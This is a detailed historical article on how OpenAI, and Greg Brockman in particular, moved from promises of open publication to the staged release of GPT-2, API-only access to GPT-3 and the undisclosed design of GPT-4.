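# Greg Brockman and OpenAI's move from open publication to staged and closed releases

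## What OpenAI promised in 2015, and the early private case for sharing less

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose founders said they would share their work. Since then it has held back one language model for nine months, offered the next only as a paid online service, published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and, in 2025, released models that anyone can download. Greg Brockman helped found the company, built some of these products, and defended several of the decisions in public.

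Brockman came to OpenAI from the payments company Stripe, where he worked from 2010 to 2015, according to his testimony in KTVU's *Live updates* from a 2026 trial. He was OpenAI's first chief technology officer and is now its president. The trial was over a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against OpenAI's change of course. Musk lost because he had sued too late. Lopatto and Lawler's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026) reports that when Brockman was asked in court what he does as president, he answered, "I do all the things." His answer doesn't show which of the company's choices were his, and the documents from the early years only partly settle that question.

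In this history, "open" can refer to a model's weights or to research disclosure. Weights are the very large set of numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines without its maker. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. Research disclosure means publishing how the model was made: its size, design, data, computing power and training method. A laboratory can do either without the other. Outsiders can use and modify a model whose weights are released, but they cannot rebuild it if the data and methods stay secret. If the laboratory instead publishes a full account but keeps the weights, a rival with enough computing power can build its own version, while someone with only a laptop has no model to run. Strictly, "open source" means releasing everything others need to study, change and rebuild a system, though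 people often use it to mean open weights.

Three more terms describe approaches between releasing everything and releasing nothing. In a staged release, the maker publishes a model in steps, such as progressively larger versions, and watches for misuse along the way. With API-only access, outsiders send requests to a model on the company's servers but never get the weights (an API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another). Iterative deployment is OpenAI's later policy of putting successive models into public use early, so that problems appear while the stakes are lower.

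### The promises and their wording

Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher the founders had hired from Google, signed the announcement "Introducing OpenAI" on 11 December 2015. It said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. This wording did not require researchers to publish their results or commit OpenAI to releasing every system it built. OpenAI's overall goal, quoted in the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". That goal gave OpenAI a reason to stop publishing if doing so ever seemed to make such a benefit less likely.

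Brockman helped draft the announcement. On 22 November 2015 he emailed Musk an early version, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public by the lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. He wanted the text to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely. Two weeks later Musk told Sam Altman, the co-founder who is now chief executive, that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent and that he was not sure Brockman understood this, even though Brockman had mentioned hiring in his email to Musk.

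The legal commitment is in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California. It states that the nonprofit "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This commits OpenAI only to making an effort for the public benefit, and the certificate does not define "when applicable". The bylaws put the corporation's activities under its board, so the directors would presumably have decided when the commitment applied. Brockman's name is on the announcement, which makes the softer promise, but he did not sign the certificate, and the 2017 form does not list him among the directors and officers.

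Altman was also planning limits on release before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 he told Musk there would be "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. In October he proposed a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later, in an email that OpenAI (2024) has since published, he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". These exchanges are evidence only about Altman and Musk, but they make it hard to argue that all the founders began with a plan of unconditional openness and later abandoned it.

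### When the open-source clause went

The clause lasted until 23 April 2020. Coverage of the trial has confused the dates. KTVU, summarising the defence's closing argument, put the amendment in 2022. The Verge described an exhibit as the articles of December 2015 but quoted from it a purpose clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area). The certificate with the 2015 filing stamp contains the open-source sentence but no AGI clause.

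The *Petition for Attorney General Action*, in which a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California to intervene against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes both versions of the articles and dates the change to 2020. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others, cites the amended articles by their exact filing date. The new text says the corporation "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable, which keeps the original hedges but replaces "open source" with "distribute". A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can describe that as distributing the technology, but not easily as open-sourcing it.

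So the original clause was still in force in 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, although the clause's words "when applicable" allowed for that.

OpenAI seems to have dropped a similar sentence from its tax returns earlier. In its 2017 California form, OpenAI wrote that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", and Fortune (2026), which compared the mission statements year by year, gives nearly the same words for 2016 and 2017. Those words appear to be missing from the 2018 and 2019 returns. Willison noted in his own comparison that by 2021 OpenAI's aim had changed from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself.

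The petitioners call the 2020 change an illegal diversion of charitable assets and say that OpenAI made it to maximise profits, though they grant that there is "reason for concern about open source AI". They cite the two versions of the certificate, which establish the change but not the motive. According to KTVU's summary of the trial, the defence said that OpenAI did not want to speed up its competitors. KTVU gets the year wrong, so its summary is weak evidence for the reason too. Still, the reason it reports is competition, whereas OpenAI had written about safety in its public documents.

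### The emails of 2016

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the released copy emailed Musk about interviews in which he and others at OpenAI had praised open-source AI. The sender argued that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make things worse, and linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

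His argument starts from a hard takeoff, in which an AI system suddenly improves so fast that others have no time to respond. If that happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything would give the knowledge to an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware, who could skip the harder work on safety and reach the takeoff first. Sutskever concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He proposed withholding research, so his argument applies to publishing research as much as to releasing finished systems.

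He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The parenthesis is awkward because in it Sutskever treats openness as a way to hire people, to be dropped at some later point. He gives no scientific or democratic reason for openness in the message, and OpenAI's public statements at the time gave candidates little warning of this view. OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a March 2024 post as proof that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Brockman is the post's first named author. Its main text cuts the quotation off with an ellipsis just before the remark about recruitment.

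The exchange is good evidence that Musk raised no objection to becoming less open, though we can't tell from his one-word reply to a whole paragraph which parts he agreed with. We learn less about Brockman. He received the argument by email within a month of the launch, so he could hardly say later that nobody had raised it, but the released thread has no reply from him. He may have agreed, objected in person, or not given it much thought.

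Better evidence of Brockman's position comes from an email he sent Musk eleven weeks later, on 21 March 2016. The email, which is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contained his proposed answer to a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote that giving the research away was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He said OpenAI would give away the benefits in every case. Musk replied that this sounded good.

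Like Sutskever, Brockman distinguishes the benefits from the science, but he is more tentative. He writes "might" where Sutskever expects less sharing, and "not to immediately share" suggests a delay more than a permanent secret. He says nothing about recruitment. He wrote this for a magazine to print, so he was evidently willing to state the exception in public. But he was writing as "we" and checking that his wording matched what Musk would say, so the statement is an agreed position as well as his own opinion.

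The fact-checker also asked whether putting advanced AI in as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection against a dangerous AI in private hands. Brockman found the idea appealing because many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad one in check, though he added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. His reasoning differs from Sutskever's on this point. Mutual checking works if progress is gradual enough for many parties to stay roughly level, but in a hard takeoff one party leaves the rest behind, and openness may have helped the wrong one do it. Neither email addresses which kind of progress is more likely, and the case for sharing depends heavily on that.

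By about 2017, when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff, its website included an exception to openness for safety. The mission page said that OpenAI published at leading conferences and open-sourced software tools. It would not "keep information private for private benefit", but in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private because of safety concerns.

### The Dota 2 bot

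One early project that OpenAI chose not to release was its bot for Dota 2, an online battle game normally played by two teams of five. In August 2017 the bot beat some of the world's best players in one-against-one matches. According to Lopatto and Lawler, Brockman said in court on 5 May 2026 that focusing on the game had been his idea (the date is from Miller, 2026). He later explained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to the decision not to open-source the technology.

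Only "had nothing" is a direct quotation. The rest is a reporter's paraphrase of testimony Brockman gave almost nine years after the event, and "contributed" allows for other reasons. But the statement did not help him, which makes it more believable. In this instance, the rivalry with DeepMind was one reason for keeping the technology private, and the report does not mention any danger from the bot.

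The way the bot improved helps explain why OpenAI cared. Brockman testified that the first version trained on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the number of cores and the bot became twice as good. By June 2017, each experiment used more than a thousand cores, according to an email from Sutskever that OpenAI published. A competitor would probably have found the training system, and the news that adding computers kept improving the bot, much more useful than a program that plays Dota.

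The founders could have argued that this was not "private benefit" in the sense of the mission page. They had set up OpenAI partly because they feared that Google would get to AGI first, and on that view a lead over DeepMind served the public. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any secret kept from a competitor. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who was by then at Tesla, gave Musk a version of it in early 2018. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete, doing research in the open might be helping Google "for free", The Verge reports.

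On 4 May OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman whether the organisation had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, and KTVU reported that he answered "No". As recorded, that answer is wrong. The mission page lists open-source software tools, and in 2016 OpenAI had released Gym, a widely used toolkit for training and testing learning programs. Brockman may have thought the question was about OpenAI's most advanced systems, or the live report may have left out a qualification. The answer helped the defence, because Musk would have had less reason to rely on a promise of open source if OpenAI was not keeping it. The next day Brockman said he had disliked Musk's plan to move the work into Tesla, partly because the work would have been secret. If his memory is accurate, he was willing to keep a particular system from a competitor but did not want a secret laboratory.

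### The 2018 Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that it said it had refined over two years. The Charter says that OpenAI publishes most of its AI research but expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards becomes more important. Sutskever had privately forecast in January 2016 that OpenAI would share less. The Charter made this company policy but left out his points about a hard takeoff and hiring.

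Security had come up in Brockman's correspondence in July 2017, when Musk sent him an article about China's AI plans and warned that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied "100% agreed" and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. He did not mention publishing, but that worry is hard to reconcile with wanting to publish everything. The Charter does not give competition as a reason to publish less, though Brockman later said it had already been a reason in the case of the Dota bot.

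## GPT-2 in 2019: the staged release and Brockman's argument for caution

Ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI held back a language model, GPT-2, for the safety reasons stated in the Charter. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue almost any passage a user gives it. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, reports that the company trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, which it found through links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted up. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or individual weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. It could stay coherent for a page or more, and about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

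OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It released a much smaller version, the code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. Outsiders therefore learned GPT-2's size, its general design and where its training text came from, but could not run the full model.

The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Brockman is not among the post's seven authors, who include Sutskever and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, but they thank him for feedback on drafts.

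### How a refusal became a staged release

In February, OpenAI wrote "we are not releasing the trained model" and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not use the term "staged release". In May it updated the same post to introduce staged release and the private sharing of larger versions with partners who would study their risks. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revised stance. By November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* referred to "our original staged release plan", which makes the sequence sound more planned than the February text suggests.

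| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What came with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text; technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of output from all four sizes; part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | Technical report; model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code; a program for detecting GPT-2's output |

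OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both sets of numbers appear in accounts of the release. The November date is from Synced (2019).

### Brockman's defence

Brockman explained the decision at length in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A condensed transcript, *Greg Brockman* (2019), is dated 21 February, but this must be wrong, because Fridman asks about "The Bitter Lesson", an essay the computer scientist Rich Sutton published in March. Brockman also speaks of the Dota 2 finals, which OpenAI's bot played on 13 April, as still to come. He was therefore defending the original refusal, before OpenAI adopted staged release.

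Brockman's argument starts from scale. GPT-2 was a larger version of a model that OpenAI had released in June 2018, and at the larger size it suddenly wrote coherent prose. OpenAI now planned to make models ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger, without knowing what they would be able to do. Brockman called the 2018 model a "good academic toy" whose benefits far outweighed its possible harms, and contrasted it with an imagined "GPT-20" with substantial capabilities. He said a developer has to draw a line somewhere between the two and start thinking about safety.

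Brockman said OpenAI "could have gone either way" and did not claim that GPT-2 was clearly over that line. He said internal discussions had produced a list of pros and cons but had not shown which outweighed the other. After the announcement, some people said OpenAI obviously should have released the model, and others said it obviously should not have. Brockman thought this disagreement "almost definitionally" made holding it back the correct decision. If it is not obvious whether something is beneficial, he said, "you should probably default to caution". The condensed transcript omits "probably", which makes his rule sound firmer than it was.

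Brockman also saw GPT-2 as practice for deciding what to do about future models. He said that models "you're definitely not going to want to release into the wild" would arrive "possibly sooner than you'd expect". He compared the problem with computer security, where someone who found a flaw once had to either tell a company that might ignore or prosecute them, or publish the flaw for anyone to exploit. The field slowly agreed that the finder should tell the company privately and go public if it does not act in time. Brockman said OpenAI might have waited until GPT-3 to begin something similar, but he was glad it had begun with GPT-2.

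The comparison with security disclosure only partly works. A security researcher stays quiet so that the company can fix the flaw, and has little reason for secrecy afterward. No single fix would protect readers from convincing fake text, so it was unclear what OpenAI was waiting for.

At Transform 2019, a conference run by the technology publication VentureBeat, Brockman put more weight on the need for practice. He said the argument that "really tipped it for us" was that later models would have both valuable and harmful uses, so "you really need to have a dry run." He wanted the field to have a norm for "how you can not share", and thought the worst outcome would be a release so damaging that it provoked a reactionary response. This argument is stronger than his argument from disagreement because a rehearsal can be useful even if GPT-2 was harmless.

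### Does disagreement justify caution?

Commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI should release the full model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in The Gradient, compared generated text with Photoshop, which loses most of its power to deceive once people know what it can do. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, argued the opposite. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release but was "not ready to claim" to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

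But defaulting to caution makes sense only if withholding is the less harmful mistake and the easier one to undo. Brockman's argument meets the second condition, since OpenAI could release the weights later but could not recall them once people had copies. The first condition is harder to establish. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the model would do serious harm and that waiting would reveal this in time, *H* is the size of that harm, *r* is the chance that someone else releases an equivalent model anyway, and *D* is the value of the research and useful applications lost during the delay. Waiting is then worthwhile roughly when *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H* is greater than *D*. The disagreement among people is evidence, at most, that *p* was not obviously zero. It is little help in estimating *r* or *D*, both of which OpenAI's critics discussed at length.

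Some of the disagreement was about publication norms rather than GPT-2 itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that many machine learning researchers criticised the decision, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it. Those in policy liked the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, "even if this particular work was not especially risky". Their approval is a reason to value the decision as practice for handling riskier research, but it is hardly evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous.

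Applied broadly, the rule would also stop almost every release, because some people will think releasing an important model is obviously right and others will think it is obviously wrong. A few determined objectors could keep a system closed for as long as they kept objecting. OpenAI did not follow the rule that far. It released the full model in November, just after its own partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Seven years later, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* called Brockman "a very vocal proponent" of putting things into the world and reacting to what happens. Brockman did not dispute the description, though it is nearly the opposite of his default in 2019.

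### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many researchers thought OpenAI was after publicity. Matt Gardner, a natural language processing researcher, complained on 19 February that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but no researchers he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote, in a message reproduced in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. The digital-rights group EFF also objected to the early access for journalists and to the misinformation that followed. A Zeus News commentary lists some of the headlines, including *Wired*'s "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public".

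Clark had responded to the general uproar four days before Gardner wrote, saying that part of the idea was "to have this conversation so we can figure out better approaches". He later told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that if none existed OpenAI had to create them. This is the same reasoning as Brockman's dry run. The motive is plausible, but a dry run did not require showing the model to reporters before other researchers could examine it. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own language model, Grover, applauded OpenAI's intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

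Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and a research director at the chip company Nvidia, was more worried about who would lose access. "It's put academics at a big disadvantage," she told The Verge, in an article that also appears on The Lowdown Blog as *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (2019). In VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, she argued that the policy hurt students and researchers in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources, and did little to stop malicious people from copying the work. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied for OpenAI that they were not highly confident good uses would outnumber bad ones, and that the company was considering giving vetted researchers access.

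By August, OpenAI had set up such partnerships with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. These let some outsiders check the full model, but four American institutions are a small part of the group Anandkumar had in mind. Fridman raised a related worry when he asked Brockman how a 13-year-old in Kansas with little or no computing hardware could contribute. Brockman answered that people can still discover important ideas on small machines, and gave the example of generative adversarial networks, a method for making images. His answer was about computing power, but releasing trained weights is one way to help people who can't afford to train a large model themselves.

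Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, tested the policy more directly by recreating the large model and publishing it in August, before OpenAI released its own. He argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting the text they produce. OpenAI had released samples of the full model's output in May so that others could work on detection. By November it had come to agree with much of Cohen's argument, and it gave easier detection as its reason for releasing the weights.

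Cohen was not the only one to replicate GPT-2. In August OpenAI said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and that Nvidia had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters. It was somewhat reassured that Hugging Face, which builds language software, and the makers of Grover had adopted similar staged releases. But in May it had already cited the likelihood of replication as a reason to release the 355-million-parameter version, and in November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It explained that it had held back the full GPT-2 to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". In those last weeks the delay could have protected people from very little, and testing the process was the main reason left for it.

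Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for something so easy to replicate but might set a precedent. Other developers tried it too. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022. The company planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

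### What the tests showed

OpenAI and its partners used the months between releases to measure some of the risks. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the result measures GPT-2's output after human selection.

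In a later Cornell survey, people gave credibility scores out of 10 to text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million model. But this also means that most of the persuasive ability the company had worried about was already public in August, with the 774-million model. Credibility scores also don't measure whether fake articles would change anyone's beliefs, or whether producing them with GPT-2 would be cheaper than paying a writer.

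OpenAI's detection program caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but detection was harder than that figure suggests. Suppose the program also classified 95 per cent of human writing correctly, and that 100 of 10,000 articles came from GPT-2. It would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five in six accusations would be false. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and found that adapting GPT-2 with further training made its text harder to catch. These results fit Brockman's remark to Fridman in the spring that telling robots from humans by their content was "a losing battle". He suggested checking where the content came from instead.

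The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far" outside such research. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of it. Others were using the model to complete computer code, correct grammar and help develop systems that answer medical questions.

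The lack of misuse is hard to interpret. OpenAI admitted it could not see every threat, and perhaps nobody misused the full model because few people had it. But the 774-million-parameter version was nearly as convincing and had been available for more than two months. On balance, the findings suggest that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared in February. The delay also gave the company evidence about these dangers, most of which it had described in February without testing.

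### Clark's view five years later

Clark (2024) revisited the decision in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*, after he had moved to Anthropic, a rival AI company. He wrote that everything on OpenAI's 2019 list of uses and misuses had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came far later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was probably filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which the list did not include.

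He thought OpenAI had gone wrong partly by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Few groups had comparable skill and resources, and misuse spread only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments to support its warnings. The company had claimed, for instance, that GPT-2 could help people impersonate others online, but had not tested the claim.

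Clark suspected that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong". He can't know this, and some groups would have built such models anyway. But if he is right, withholding GPT-2 made it more likely that someone else would release an equivalent, which weakens the case for caution. Brockman did not consider this possibility in the interview.

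The cost of training fell quickly too. Clark put it at no more than about $100,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 and at most $500 for an equivalent in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a GPT-2-class model at around $20. This fall in cost counts more against keeping any given level of ability secret for long than against a nine-month delay. It does not settle what to do about the newest models, which Brockman said nobody would want to release into the wild. Other developers had already decided differently, and Willison noted that models much larger than GPT-2 were openly available.

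## GPT-3 and GPT-4, 2020 to 2023: access by API, then silence on how the model was built

After sharing the weights of GPT-2, OpenAI withheld those of GPT-3 in 2020 but explained in detail how it had made the model. In 2023 it withheld the weights of GPT-4 and most of the explanation too. Brockman helped announce the API that let outsiders use GPT-3, and he presented GPT-4 to the public.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-3

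*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. GPT-3 keeps GPT-2's design, except that some layers look back over only part of the preceding text. The paper gives the dimensions and main training settings of all eight versions trained, the smallest of which has 125 million parameters.

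"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, also listed the training data. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60 per cent. An expanded version of GPT-2's web collection made up 22 per cent, two collections of books 8 per cent each, and Wikipedia 3 per cent (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). The model read 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, during training. An appendix covers the computing power, which a reader can also estimate from the other figures. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 175 billion parameters needed about 3 × 10²³ operations.

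Brown and colleagues reported that they had tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They did not identify the books in the training data, which they called "two internet-based books corpora". Nobody could reassemble the exact data, but a well-funded laboratory had most of what it needed to build a similar model. In 2022 a project led by Hugging Face released BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters.

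Brockman is not among the paper's 31 authors. His name is on the product that followed.

### The API

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020, seven weeks after the company replaced "open source" with "distribute" in its articles. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, according to Vanian's *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (2020). It began as a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

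A developer's program sends text to the model, and the model returns a continuation. The developer can steer the model by putting a few examples in the text, or have it trained further on a set of examples.

Because every API request passes through its servers, OpenAI can charge for use, watch for abuse and cut off users. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) said it would review each application before its public release, considering how risky and open-ended it was and who would use it. It was most wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It also said it would end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns.

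OpenAI could also change the models behind the API, and said it was "constantly upgrading" its technology. Developers got improvements without any effort, but a researcher trying to repeat an experiment might find that the model had changed. Tens of thousands of people had applied to OpenAI's academic access programme, which started with "a very limited number of researchers". Anandkumar's complaint about GPT-2 applies more strongly to GPT-3, because OpenAI later released GPT-2's weights but not GPT-3's.

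The announcement names three authors in alphabetical order: Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder. The byline shows that Brockman publicly supported the API, but it doesn't show how much of it he built.

### OpenAI's reasons and Brockman's

In the announcement's Q&A, updated that September, OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few organisations except big companies could run them, but small businesses could afford to use them through the API. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by changing who had access, which it could not do once people had the weights.

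The models' size is a reason to offer an API but not to withhold the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer. But the smallest of the eight versions was about the size of the first GPT-2 model OpenAI released, and OpenAI withheld the weights of all eight.

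The first reason OpenAI listed in 2020 for keeping GPT-3's weights was money. Control over misuse is a better reason, though the GPT-2 experiment does not obviously support it. OpenAI later told the NTIA, an American government agency then considering policy on open weights, that seeing no significant misuse of GPT-2 had made it confident enough to release the full model. It then chose a more restrictive method for GPT-3, which it described as much more capable than any earlier language model. The two decisions are consistent, because a more capable model can do more harm.

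Brockman was OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer when Tech Brew interviewed him in December 2020 for *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*. He called GPT-3 and its API OpenAI's first general-purpose system "that's immediately commercially valuable". On misuse, he said that developers of powerful technology could not simply leave it to the world to decide how to use it, because "There's no undo button for open source." His main example was the decision not to open-source GPT-2, although OpenAI had released the full model more than a year before the interview.

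His argument fits GPT-3 better, because OpenAI can cut off an API customer, though it can't recall text that the customer has already spread. The same reasoning could have been used against publishing the detailed research paper OpenAI had just released, since a paper can't be recalled either, but in 2020 OpenAI applied it only to the weights.

Selling access also helped OpenAI learn how its technology could be used. Brockman said on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, that start-ups are supposed to begin with a problem to solve, but OpenAI "chased the technology without any idea of how it would be applied". The API let outside developers look for applications while OpenAI watched what worked. By May 2023 the company was worth nearly $30 billion, according to *OpenAI ignored the ‘have a problem to solve’ rule* (Mollman, 2023).

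### The Microsoft licence

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that the deal would help Microsoft expand its AI platform "in a way that democratizes AI technology". In its own statement the same day, OpenAI (2020) left out the word "exclusive" and assured API customers that nothing would change for them.

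Other companies could still send requests to GPT-3, but only Microsoft would get its code and the advances behind it, GeekWire reported. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's computers. The two companies did not disclose the terms of the licence, according to InfoQ (2020).

Musk tweeted that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, as quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*. Etzioni told GeekWire that OpenAI should change its name to "ClosedAI" because it was a for-profit company "for all intents and purposes". But Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had to become more commercial to compete with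 corporate laboratories.

Domingos's defence plausibly explains why OpenAI needed money. The exclusivity of Microsoft's licence is harder to justify on safety grounds, and Microsoft's money and computers explain it better. OpenAI might reasonably have wanted few licensees, since each extra copy of a model is another chance for a leak, but an exclusive contract shuts out even a careful second licensee.

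Domingos also said that GPT-3 was "not a fundamental advance" but a scaled-up version of existing technology, "as OpenAI's paper on it makes clear". He could make that judgement because OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, but nobody outside the company could do the same for GPT-4.

### Brockman's livestream and the GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Brockman demonstrated it live for developers. Willison (2023) counted 25 minutes of demonstrations and was most struck when Brockman pasted in part of the American tax code and GPT-4 worked through tax questions step by step, citing the passages it used. Semafor's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things* reports that Brockman also had it summarise a blog post in a sentence whose words all began with the same letter, and repeated this with A, G and Q. GPT-4 also explained why a drawing of a squirrel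 photographing a nut was funny. Appuals' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Demonstrates GPT-4’s Capabilities in Developer Livestream* describes another demonstration, in which GPT-4 helped build a bot for the chat service Discord.

In the best-known part of the GPT-4 livestream, Brockman used his phone to photograph a simple website layout he had scribbled in a notebook. GPT-4 turned the photo into working code, which he pasted into CodePen, a website for trying out web pages. CodePen's blog quotes a count of 1.5 million views of the livestream in 20 hours. Few viewers could repeat the demonstration, because OpenAI had not yet opened GPT-4's image features to the public.

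Brockman described in general terms how OpenAI had made the model. In a clip transcribed as CEOInterviews' *Greg Brockman on AI capabilities*, he said it had learned by predicting what comes next "across an unimaginably large amount of content". In CEOInterviews' *Greg Brockman on GPT-4 development*, he said OpenAI had focused on GPT-4 for two years, starting by rebuilding its whole training system, and had then tested the model's abilities and risks and adjusted its behaviour.

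OpenAI's 98-page technical report, published the same day, adds little about how GPT-4 was built. OpenAI identified GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and said it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons for withholding further details about how GPT-4 was built.

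| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Kept | Kept |
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Design | Dimensions of all eight versions | General type only |
| Training data | Five sources and their shares | Withheld |
| Hardware and computing power | Published | Withheld |
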